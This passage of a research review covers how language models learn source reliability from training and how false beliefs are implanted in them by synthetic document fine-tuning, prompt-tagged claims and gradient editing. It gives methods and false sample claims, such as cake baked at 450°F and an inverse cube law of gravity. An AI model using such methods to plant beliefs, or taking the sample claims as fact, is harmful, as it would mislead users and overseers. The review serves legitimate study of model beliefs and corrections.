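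The random tags are one control, because the model could have learned to treat them differently only from the first stage. Another is a set of first-stage aliases that had answers but no definitions. Compared with these aliases, correct definitions improved the model's answers to new questions and incorrect ones made them slightly worse, so the model still used the unreliable definitions to some extent.

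A third tag appeared only in the second stage. When asked for names, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers can't explain why. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount definitions with the unreliable tag, and did little to make it rely on those with the reliable one. But when the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

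The effect became noticeable in Pythia models at 1 billion parameters. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, the larger GPT-Neo models and an image classifier. The evidence was mixed for T5-3B, which has a different design. A very small network trained from scratch on lists of numbers showed a weak effect, which disappeared when the researchers gave it more training questions about each alias. Its accuracy could then reach 99%, and the definitions made no difference. A retraction experiment could fail in the same way if the rest of the corpus made the answers too easy to learn without the retraction notices.

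### When the tag and the evidence disagree

In this experiment, the unreliable tag works much like a retraction that is always right. With that tag, "abc Socrates" in effect means that abc is not Socrates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the tags as something like "is" and "is not". A true definition with the unreliable tag would then be like a wrong retraction, and one of their follow-up experiments included such definitions.

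That experiment varied the share of definitions that matched their tag's usual meaning. At 50%, the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them and relied more on definitions that agreed with the answers. As the share rose, the tags had more influence, and at 95% they outweighed the answers. The model was then more likely to give the name from a false definition with the reliable tag than the name from a true definition with the unreliable tag.

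An ideal reader would rely more on the answers than on the tag. If abc lived in the UK according to the answers, then abc is not Socrates, whatever the tag on the definition. The model's training data included five answers about each alias, but the tag had more influence. If retractions work the same way, a model that has learned to rely on an archivist who is right 95% of the time may also accept his rare mistakes, even when other documents show that they are mistakes. It would then be relying on a marker of reliability rather than tracking the truth. A larger model might make better use of the answers.

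The tag's position also mattered. When the tag came after the person's name, it had no effect on naming questions and a weaker effect on the others, probably because the model predicts text from left to right and has already predicted the name by the time it reaches the tag. *Formality is Favored* reports a similar effect of position for newspaper names. The model's activations separated the two groups of newspapers when the names came at the start of each biography, but not when they came at the end.

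A retraction comes after the claim it corrects, so a notice at the end of a document may do little to change how a model learns the claim. A notice that repeats the claim, such as "Notice: the bridge at Orlen did not open in 1931", puts the marker before the date. But it also pairs Orlen with 1931 again, which could strengthen the claim if the model learns mainly from repetition.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues can only partly explain how the effect arises. They compared gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's weights. After the first stage, the gradients for a new definition and its matching questions were more alike when the definition had the reliable tag. Learning such a definition should therefore also help the model answer questions about it. The effect weakened with larger training batches, as expected from this explanation, but the model's general performance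 also fell.

They also fitted a probe to the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias. With the usual word order, the probe couldn't detect which tag the alias's definition had carried. They therefore think it unlikely that the model recalls the tag and uses it to judge the definition each time it answers. The tag may instead affect how the model stores the definition. If that also holds for retractions, a model that later learns that an archivist is careless might not restore the claims he wrongly retracted.

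### Two news sources with a known record

In *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), the sources have ordinary names and directly contradict each other. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each description began with the name of a fictitious publication, TechNews or BusinessNews, and the two publications gave each chatbot a different task. For example, one publication might say that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and the other that it replies with antonyms.

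For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained "demonstrations". In this experiment, these were further descriptions with no source, which matched TechNews at a set rate and BusinessNews the rest of the time. The researchers then asked the model for the tasks of the other 20 chatbots, for which it had only the conflicting reports:

| Demonstrations that matched TechNews | Model's answers that matched TechNews |
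|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five rounds of fine-tuning. In the last row, the two sources were equally reliable, so a model with no preference would match TechNews about half the time. The 60% may be due to chance, or the model may have treated a technology publication as more reliable about chatbots.

Berglund and colleagues call these figures accuracies, but they measure agreement with TechNews. If TechNews is right for 75% of all the chatbots, a model that always repeats it will score 100% on this measure and be right 75% of the time. Repeating TechNews is still the best the model can do for chatbots with no demonstrations, since it has no other evidence about them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would reject a TechNews report that other evidence contradicted, which would be equivalent to rejecting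 a wrong retraction.

The test also only required the model to state each chatbot's task. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description, for instance by answering in German, were inconclusive.

### Agreement with other text

In both experiments, the training data indicated which source to trust. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the answers agreed with the definitions that carried one tag, and in the GPT-3 experiment, the demonstrations usually repeated one publication. Neither model could check whether the answers or demonstrations were correct. If the definition of abc as Socrates were correct and all five answers about abc were wrong, the text would be identical and the first model would learn the same distrust of the tag. A predictor cannot identify honest witnesses from their testimony alone for the same reason.

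*Formality is Favored* shows the effect of agreement when none of the conflicting claims is true. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave them conflicting biographies attributed to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of the people, they added unattributed biographies that supported one version or the other, then tested the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the rest. The model preferred the version from whichever group more of the added biographies had supported, and it had almost no preference when they were evenly divided.

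In another version, every biography cited the same newspaper, and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, showed which group the biography belonged to. Even with this less obvious marker, the model again learned to prefer the group that agreed with most of the other text. The preference developed gradually, levelling off after about ten passes through the data when nine in ten biographies supported one group of newspapers.

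The model already preferred newspaper style to a novel's style in about 64% of test pairs, but agreement could override this preference. Evenly divided support removed it, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it. The people were invented, so neither version was true; the model learned which style agreed with the majority.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the results of Krasheninnikov and Berglund as a form of abduction, or inference to the explanation that best fits the data. On this account, a model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain why other documents agree with it. But documents can also agree because they share a mistake. If many of them copied a wrong date from an almanac, an archivist who believed the almanac would appear reliable, while one who had checked the date would not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that widespread conspiracy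 theories or misunderstandings could make unreliable sources look consistent.

### Evidence that models ignore credibility

*Believe It or Not* tested whether the sources named in synthetic documents affect what a model learns from fine-tuning, and found little effect. The researchers rewrote documents supporting a false fact in several ways. One version named real, well-known people and institutions, another named believable invented ones, and a third named none. The model accepted the false fact about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. The model's belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly.

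This result limits the earlier findings but doesn't contradict them. The experiment tested whether the model had already learned from ordinary text to give more weight to famous institutions, and whether this made a difference when thousands of documents agreed. The training included no evidence that one kind of institution was more often right, whereas the first stage had included such evidence for the tags. The rewritten documents also all supported the same fact, so the model never had to choose between sources, as it would with a retraction, where at least two documents conflict.

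Studies of prompts also suggest that a model can contain some information about a source's reliability but make little use of it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading claims from different sources. The size of the change barely correlated with a source's reliability (0.03) and only slightly more with its popularity (0.07). Yet when the models were asked to rate the sources, their ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.41. Bigger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim was true, but not at giving more weight to reliable sources.

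Stating a source's record doesn't always help. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told versions of Gemma and Qwen that a predictor was right 25% of the time on questions with four options, and otherwise picked one of the wrong options at random. The predictor's choice therefore gave no information, but both models still moved substantially towards it. They did so even when the stated rate was 0%, which meant that option was certainly wrong.

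Models also differ widely in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), researchers varied the stated reliability of a source that recommended a wrong answer. Raising it from 20% to 90% increased the rate of following the source from 1.3% to 58.6% for Gemma, but only from 7.4% to 9.6% for GPT-5.4. The researchers caution that these figures don't show which model's trust was closer to ideal, since that also depends on how confident each model was in its own answer.

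Repetition can also interfere with a model's preference for more credible sources. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a less credible version could reverse that preference. They then developed a method that reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences, so the effects of repetition and source credibility are at least partly separable.

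A source may also be reliable on one subject and not on another, like an archivist who dates stone bridges correctly and iron ones wrongly. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants identical track records, then compares how far models extend trust to natural and to spiritual explanations of the same event.

These prompt studies show that an experimenter should measure separately whether a model has learned a source's record and whether it uses that record to answer questions. They don't show what a model would learn from training on many examples of a source being right or wrong.

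### Attaching the tags to retractions

To test retractions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' design also needs claims that can be retracted and two offices that retract them. Suppose the first stage contains untagged claims such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Offices A and B issue equal numbers of retractions. Each office has its own random tag, but both use the same invented word for a denial. According to the answered questions, 90% of A's retractions are right, compared with 50% of B's. Claims that neither office retracts are right half the time.

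The second stage contains claims and retractions about new aliases. For most of these, there are no answered questions. For a few, the experimenter adds several answers that fit the claim, so that the retraction is wrong and the model has evidence against it. Depending on what it learned in the first stage, the model should give these probabilities that the original claim is right:

| What the model learned | After a retraction by A | After a retraction by B | After a wrong retraction by A, with answers that support the claim |
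|---|---|---|---|
| To accept every retraction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| How often retractions are right overall | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The record of each office | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| The record of each office, and how to check it against other evidence | 10% | 50% | Close to 100% |

The first two columns of predictions show whether the model has learned what each tag means. The last column shows whether it can ignore that meaning, which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model failed to do when its tags were 95% reliable. The person's name should come last in each retraction, since the tags had little effect when the name appeared elsewhere.

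An invented word for denial also avoids relying on plain English, which may not work well in fine-tuning. In a small side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags. The model was more likely to accept the "is" statements than the "is not" ones when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country.

Berglund and colleagues' design needs even fewer changes. BusinessNews describes a chatbot's task, and TechNews publishes a correction giving a different one. The experimenter varies how often the demonstrations match the corrections, from 0% to 100%. A model that has learned TechNews's record should accept its corrections when the rate is above 50% and keep the original descriptions when it is below. A model that always accepts corrections would follow TechNews even at 25%, when three in four corrections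 are wrong. The publications should swap roles in half of the runs, in case the model favors TechNews because of its name.

In both designs, a model could still succeed by learning which source agrees with most other text. The experimenter could test for this by returning to the bridges and making most of the documents wrong. For each of several hundred towns, nine documents copy a false opening year from an almanac, and one records the date of the bridge's fiftieth anniversary, from which the true year can be calculated. Office A's retractions match the almanac, and office B's match the true dates. Both offices then retract claims about new towns, for which the corpus has neither almanac copies nor anniversaries. A model that goes by the number of agreeing documents should favor A's retractions. It should favor B's only if it has used the anniversaries to work out that the nine documents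 were wrong.

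## Implanting false beliefs with synthetic documents and testing them

A study of retractions needs a model that believes a claim before anyone retracts it. Berglund and colleagues' GPT-3 model could state a chatbot's task, but it may only have been repeating what it had read. If a model only repeats a claim, a retraction might stop the repetition without changing any belief. The experimenter therefore needs a reliable way to implant a belief and tests that distinguish belief from repetition.

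### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

*Believe It or Not* implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that already works as an assistant, by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). One of the claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It gives background and consequences, and settles questions that the bare claim leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year still be the same length?
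2. A language model lists kinds of documents that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and proposes specific documents of each kind.
3. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then criticises and revises them. The revisions help mainly by making the documents consistent with the description and more direct about the claim. Making them more realistic matters much less.
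4. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and leave the tag out of the loss. Without these precautions, the model tends to mention the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
5. They fine-tune the model to predict the mixture, using LoRA.

Models usually came to believe the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. When the researchers replaced these varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that only indirectly involved the claim. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of paraphrases of one retraction notice might recite the notice and still reason from the retracted claim.

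### Tests of belief

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and grouped them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew:

| Kind of claim | Example | Number of claims | Belief when challenged | Stricter truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | 5 | Mostly survives | Misses all the false claims |
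| Event before the training data ends | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | 5 | Mostly survives | Misses 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | 5 | Mostly survives | Detects them |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 | Often collapses | Detects them |

The first tests checked whether the model used a claim without being reminded of it. For the baking claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

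For comparison, the researchers put each claim in the original model's system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question. They tried 20 persuasive prompts per claim and kept the best. The prompted model also used the claims in related tasks. Using a claim therefore doesn't prove that a model believes it, because the model could be following instructions.

The SDF models held on to false beliefs under challenge better than the prompted models did. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the SDF models' belief, while the prompted models often returned to the truth. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. An SDF model defended the false Kansas result throughout, citing rural turnout and other invented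 details from its training documents. The prompted model eventually conceded that its story was "problematic".

Extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that training may not have rewarded models for questioning their own beliefs, in which case future models could behave differently.

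Another test used situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. In these situations, a model that was only asked to pretend a claim was true gave the false answer much less often than an SDF model did. This held for both subtle claims and events before the end of the training data, and it is evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to play along.

### What the probes detected

A truth probe fitted to ordinary facts usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. The results were similar for models trained on synthetic documents and for prompted models, even though the prompted models abandoned the claim when challenged. Classifying a claim as true with the probe is therefore not enough to show that a model's belief in it is stable.

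The stricter test looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not altered. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

The implanted true claims were an important control. Without them, the probe could have learned to recognise any claim from synthetic documents, whether true or false. When the researchers left them out, the probe detected more of the false events set before the training cutoff.

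Even with this control, the probe may have detected something other than falsity. Part of its signal came from features associated with hypothetical situations and with things being normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, so the probe could have separated "surprising" from "unsurprising". Retraction notices might create a similar difference, so the true claims in a retraction study should have notices in the same style.

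### Why blatantly false claims stay fragile

A model can accept a claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a passage stating it. Models also usually rejected blatant falsehoods when the researchers showed them the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely.

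The likely explanation is that the training added a new answer without removing the old one. A blatant falsehood conflicts with many other things the model has learned, and a request for criticism leads the model to use that knowledge. An invented event dated after the training data ends conflicts with much less. The experiments don't establish this mechanism directly, but the probability that the original model gave to the false option in a two-choice question did predict how well SDF would work. For most tests, r² was near 0.6, meaning that this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's ratings of a claim's plausibility were less predictive.

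Blatant falsehoods also needed more varied evidence. One was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that most code reviewers obey. The model's answers were consistent with this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% of the time after training on 2,000 documents repeated to keep the amount of training the same. The same reduction did not weaken belief in the more plausible claims.

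A blatant falsehood is therefore a poor choice for a retraction study. If the model gave the inverse square law after a retraction, it might be using an answer it had never lost.

### Training on a mixture of true and false statements

SDF documents all agree, whereas a corpus with retractions contains both sides of a dispute. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied a simple kind of disagreement. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-known items. Each item had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The statements imitated news, encyclopedias, forums and other sources, and the researchers varied the share that gave the wrong answer:

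| False statements in training | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

(The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its detailed results show that this applies only from 90%.)

Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither the true nor the false version. When the text contained equal numbers of true and false statements, this leaves roughly a third to a half of answers correct, so the models kept at most a modest preference for what they had learned in pretraining. When 90% of the statements were false, the remaining true ones did not preserve that knowledge.

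The models appear to have learned from frequency, as an ideal predictor would have here. Nothing in the training text indicated which version would come next, so the best prediction was to give the false answer a probability equal to its share of the statements, whatever other information the model had about France. The result shows that true statements elsewhere in the corpus don't automatically cancel false ones. But the experiment didn't test what happens when a claim's truth helps to predict the text, as it does when an archivist retracts wrong claims more often than right ones.

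A model's preference often stayed steady for a long stretch of training, then suddenly switched to the false answer. When all the statements were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. That is far less than the millions of tokens SDF usually needed, but Churina and colleagues mainly tested direct answers to questions their training text had covered. Such answers can change without the model applying the new claim elsewhere.

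Their results also differ from those of *Believe It or Not* in that beliefs about common, concrete facts changed more than beliefs about specialised ones. Perhaps replacing one familiar word with another is easier than making a model reason from a false physical law. An experimenter should therefore measure how readily a model adopts each false claim instead of assuming that common facts are the hardest to displace.

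Churina and colleagues restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases by copying activations from a model without the false training into the altered one. This helps locate the change, mostly in the network's later layers. But the copied activations came from a model that still gave the right answer, so the recovery is weak evidence that the altered model had retained the correct answer.

### Claims that a model reads in its prompt

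SDF requires a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about half a million documents covering 1,025 claims. Each document came after a tagged statement of its claim, and the loss was computed only on the document. Some claims were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tags as a sign of falsehood. Other training examples taught the model to behave normally when the tags were empty or irrelevant.

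They then tested the model on claims it had not seen in training. An answer counted as belief only if the model followed the claim and never mentioned the tag or prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. In a separate series of training runs, the share of answers to simple questions that counted as belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. All of these claims came from the same generator, though, and the rates were lower on claims from two public datasets.

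The trained model came close to ordinary SDF on some questions about a claim's consequences, but it abandoned the claim more often when challenged. In one test, a user asked whether a claim was accurate and then twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. The original model kept the false claim in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained one in 47%. Further training that rewarded the model for using claims without citing the tag raised this to 55%, still below the rate for models with SDF on the particular claim. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward also trains directly against their measure of belief, so it could teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without deepening the belief.

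They looked for internal signs of disbelief with a *Jacobian lens*, a method that translates activations partway through a model into the words they make more likely. At each of the middle layers, they counted how many of the ten leading words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". These are the average counts just after the model had read a claim:

| Model and claim | Average number of falsity words |
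|---|---|
| Original model, false claim | 0.534 |
| Original model, true claim | 0.007 |
| Model trained to accept tagged claims, false claim | 0.013 |
| Model trained to accept tagged claims, true claim | 0.010 |
| SDF model, the false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model, a false claim implanted in another model | 0.324 |

The original model showed a clear sign of falsity that almost disappeared in the trained model. The last two rows show that SDF on one claim did not remove this sign for every falsehood. This supports the view that the training changed more than the model's answers.

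But the trained model may also have become less sceptical of prompts in general. When Sutradhar and Roger put ordinary false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the average count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. A low count might therefore mean that the model had stopped checking what it read, without accepting it as true.

The readings also didn't reliably predict which beliefs would survive pushback. In the model without the extra reward training, the correlation between a claim's falsity reading and how often the model kept the claim was 0.03, essentially zero. With the reward training it was −0.37, so claims with higher falsity readings tended to survive less often. Researchers testing a retraction should therefore report both the internal reading and the model's behaviour, since one can't replace the other.

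Ordinary SDF also made models more likely to accept invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented entities, such as the "Ondari River", were real. The average probability of "real" was 0.8% for the original model, 34.3% for models with SDF on a single claim, and 11.6% for the model trained on tagged claims. An experimenter who implants a belief about the bridge at Orlen should therefore also ask about invented bridges that never appeared in training. Otherwise, a general readiness to accept invented things could be mistaken for a specific belief.

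### Asserting a claim while still registering it as false

A model can learn to give false answers consistently and still favour the truth when choosing between options. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers ranged from slightly wrong to nonsensical. On new questions, the trained models wrote answers about as wrong as those in their training data, but they still gave more probability to the true answer when choosing between written options.

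The models' internal picture of the facts may still have changed. A truth probe was worse at distinguishing the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth, especially after training on the most wrong answers. A simpler explanation for the multiple-choice result may be that the models learned a way of writing answers that did not carry over to choosing between options.

A second experiment used 12 recent events for which the original model strongly preferred the true outcome. For each event, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues prepared two sets of training answers that asserted the same false outcome. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the new model learned only from the resulting conversations.

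All the trained models asserted the false outcome on new questions, but the truth probe's results depended on the kind of training. In most models trained on answers from the coherent story, the probe scored the false outcome higher than the true one. In models trained on the instructed answers, the true outcome more often still scored higher, by a margin that varied between events. Models with a larger margin in favour of the true outcome also gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that the probe was measuring something that affects behaviour more widely.

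This difference could change the conclusion of a retraction study. Suppose both models go back to stating the true outcome after reading a retraction. The model trained on the story may have revised a belief, while the other may only have stopped asserting something it never accepted, even though their answers before and after the retraction could be identical.

### Choosing a belief to retract

An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by keeping only claims that pass several tests before the retraction. The model should state the claim, prefer it in multiple-choice questions, use it in related tasks and defend it when challenged. Its probe readings should also favour the claim. Repeating these tests after the retraction would show whether the model had changed its belief or only its direct answer.

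The retractions should appear in training, because a model may accept a correction in its prompt whether or not the correction is true. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers made it appear that an SDF model had searched the web and found the true account. Its belief in the false claim fell substantially, much more than when another model argued with it. But the original model often accepted a false account presented in the same way, and for most kinds of claim the two effects were about equally large. A model that drops a false belief after reading a correction in its prompt may therefore be deferring to the prompt.

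The missing comparison is training on wrong retractions, meaning retractions of true claims. The experimenter could implant equal numbers of true and false claims, each with the same number of documents, then retract half of each kind in identical wording. Only a model that tracks the truth should then keep believing more of the true claims than the false ones.

For events before the training data ends, however, many of the true claims already appeared in pretraining, so the model could keep them because they were frequent. Using later events avoids this problem but leaves the model without independent evidence about which claims are true. The experimenter could supply some in separate documents, just as the anniversaries provide evidence about the bridges.

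True and false claims about later events would still need to be matched for plausibility. *Believe It or Not* used surprising real events for this category, which made the false versions seem more plausible to the original model than the truth. In a retraction study, that difference could make a model abandon true claims more readily than false ones, even if it had learned nothing from the retractions. Pairing true and false claims that the original model considers about equally likely would remove most of this bias.

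## Fine-tuning on documents that call their own claims false

The simplest way to train a model on a denial is to put the denial in the same document as the claim, for example by adding a warning to the top of each synthetic document that would normally implant a false belief. This puts the warning before the claim, where random reliability tags had the most effect. A person who read thousands of such documents would learn a detailed story and that it was false, but the two models tested mostly learned the story as fact.

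### Warnings that made little difference

*Believe It or Not* tested warnings to find out whether its method would still work on models that recognise synthetic text. The researchers implanted false claims in the usual way, but began every document with a sentence describing it as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". They also tried a longer warning that summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. In other versions, they trained the model on conversations instead of documents, or told it to pretend that the story was true:

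| What the researchers added | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Short warning at the top of each document | Weaker for blatant falsehoods, little or no change for other claims |
| Longer warning that identified the untrue parts | The same |
| More conspicuous warning: "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" | The same |
| Warning in each training conversation | Weaker for blatant falsehoods, no change for other claims |
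| Instruction to pretend, in each document | No belief in blatant falsehoods; for other claims, much weaker on one test |
| Instruction to pretend, in each training conversation | No belief in any kind of claim |

The paper shows these results in bar charts, without percentages. The instruction to pretend worked best in the system prompt of a conversation, where the researchers gave the false story, labelled it false and told the model to act as if it were true. They removed this prompt before testing.

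When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the warning and identified the contents as false. Even without warnings, the original model rated documents on most of the topics as looking highly synthetic, often nearly as much as documents with a warning. It still came to believe the claims when the researchers trained it on those documents.

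Training also changed these ratings. A model with an implanted claim rated the documents about that claim as more realistic than the original model did. Models trained on the false stories about the Kansas vote and a drug approval rated those documents as more realistic than ordinary web text. Experimenters should therefore test whether a model can detect unreliable documents before training it on them.

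Giving models an explanation of synthetic document fine-tuning didn't protect them from the false claims either, and their belief stayed about the same. In one test, the researchers trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the method, then implanted the false claims. In another, they put the post in the prompt of models that already had the false beliefs.

The warnings may have had a partial effect on plausible claims that these results don't show. Such claims usually take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the researchers normally train on 40,000. If a warning reduced the effect of each document by three quarters, 40,000 documents with warnings would have the effect of 10,000 without them, which is enough to implant a plausible claim but perhaps not a blatant falsehood. The results would then look much like those in the table. A comparison using only 2,000 documents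 would be more likely to reveal a partial effect.

### Warnings about people who don't exist

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested stronger warnings on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Penman calls the failure *Negation Neglect*, after a 2026 paper on the effect by Mayne and colleagues, and took the documents for two of the four tests from that paper. One set of about 10,000 documents describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The other describes an invented dentist in Portland. The remaining tests used short passages about 24 invented novelists and 50 invented subjects from different fields, with a separate, brief round of fine-tuning for each.

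The warnings came before and after the text. One of them, four sentences long, described the contents as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". After fine-tuning, Penman asked the model about each subject without showing it any documents. An answer counted as resisting the claim if it coherently treated the content as false. Inventing opening hours for the dentist's practice counted as accepting the claim, even if the model didn't repeat anything from the documents.

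| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without warnings, with edited gradients | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

*(Share of answers that resisted the claim.)*

Averaged over the four tests, the model resisted the claims in about 9% of answers when its documents had warnings and 15% when they didn't. The dentist test accounts for the entire difference, and its figure without warnings is very uncertain (30%, plus or minus 20 points). For Sheeran, resistance was 22% with or without warnings, which probably reflects the model's prior knowledge of him or the race. Warnings clearly raised resistance only on the mixed subjects, and by just five points.

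The invented people make this a useful test because the model had no earlier knowledge of them and could learn that they were fictional only from the warnings. A correct answer about Sheeran might instead come from what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Editing the gradient instead of the text

Penman then removed the warnings and changed how the model learned from the documents. Penman trained a set of small networks, called Goggles, to correct each document's gradient (the direction in which it pushes the weights) before the weights change. The procedure has four steps:

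1. The original model receives a prompt with a fabricated passage, a statement that the passage is fictional and, where there is one, the corresponding real fact. Penman records the probabilities it gives to each word of its answers to questions about the passage.
2. A fresh copy of the model trains on documents about the same subject, with no statement that they are fictional. Goggles correct the gradients during this training.
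3. Penman compares the copy's probabilities with the recorded ones and adjusts Goggles to bring them closer together. A second comparison, on unrelated questions, discourages other changes to the model.
4. After doing this for about 4,000 subjects, Penman freezes Goggles and uses them on new documents.

Goggles operate only during fine-tuning. The trained model answers questions without them, and without any statement about fiction in its prompt.

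Penman reports that models trained this way identified the content as fictional roughly 91% of the time. That figure is approximate, because the four results in the table average 88% and an appendix gives 90% instead of 94% for Sheeran. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning stayed within the margin of error of the original model's. The models still learned the details of the stories. For example, after training on a fabricated biomedical document, a model reproduced the content but presented it as fictional.

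On the Sheeran and dentist documents, resistance rose early and stayed high through the end of the 656 training steps. The percentages in the table are averages over the last 56 steps. But Goggles corrected the gradients from those documents throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the model would keep treating the claims as fictional if training continued on the same documents without Goggles. A version of Goggles that Penman trained only on short runs reached just 32% on the Sheeran documents, and the model's general abilities collapsed.

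Penman also trained Goggles to make models attribute false content to a safety evaluation by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This explanation of the documents' origin was invented. The models resisted the claims in 90% to 99% of answers. They cited Redwood 79% of the time when they resisted the claims about the dentist, and never mentioned Redwood in answers to neutral questions. Goggles can therefore teach a model true or false explanations of its training data.

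One author did this work on one base model with 8 billion parameters, using LoRA for all the fine-tuning. The margins of error come from shuffling the documents for a single trained set of Goggles, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another set. The base model judged the answers about the novelists and mixed subjects. Penman warns that Goggles have no effect when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, is lower than the one they were trained with. Yet the two long runs used a tenth of that rate and still produced high resistance, so it is unclear when this limit applies.

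### Why a warning can work in a prompt but fail in training

Unlike a warning in a prompt, which only has to affect the answer that follows it, a warning in training has to change the weights so that later answers reflect what it meant even when the prompt contains no warning.

Models can mishandle negation even when it appears in a prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. When models did handle negation, they suppressed the original answer and promoted another candidate, such as Paris. A model could do this when "not" is in the prompt without changing its stored link between Spain and Madrid. That might help explain why training on denials leaves a belief in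 place, although Yoon and colleagues studied how models answer questions, not what they learn from denials in training.

#### Too few warning tokens

Penman suggests that the model may neglect a warning because it is so much shorter than the document. The short warning in *Believe It or Not* has about 20 tokens and the average document about 500, so the warning makes up about 4% of the text. Most of the reduction in loss therefore comes from predicting the document itself.

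The evidence suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. The longer warnings in *Believe It or Not* worked no better on plausible claims. Two warnings as long as Penman's four-sentence example, placed around a 500-token document, would make up about a quarter of the text, yet Penman's warnings had little effect. But neither experiment varied only the length of the warning. The longer warnings in *Believe It or Not* also retold the false story, which could have reinforced it. A better test would keep the documents the same and repeat a warning that doesn't mention the claim until it made up 5%, 25% or 50% of the text.

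#### No reward for using the warning

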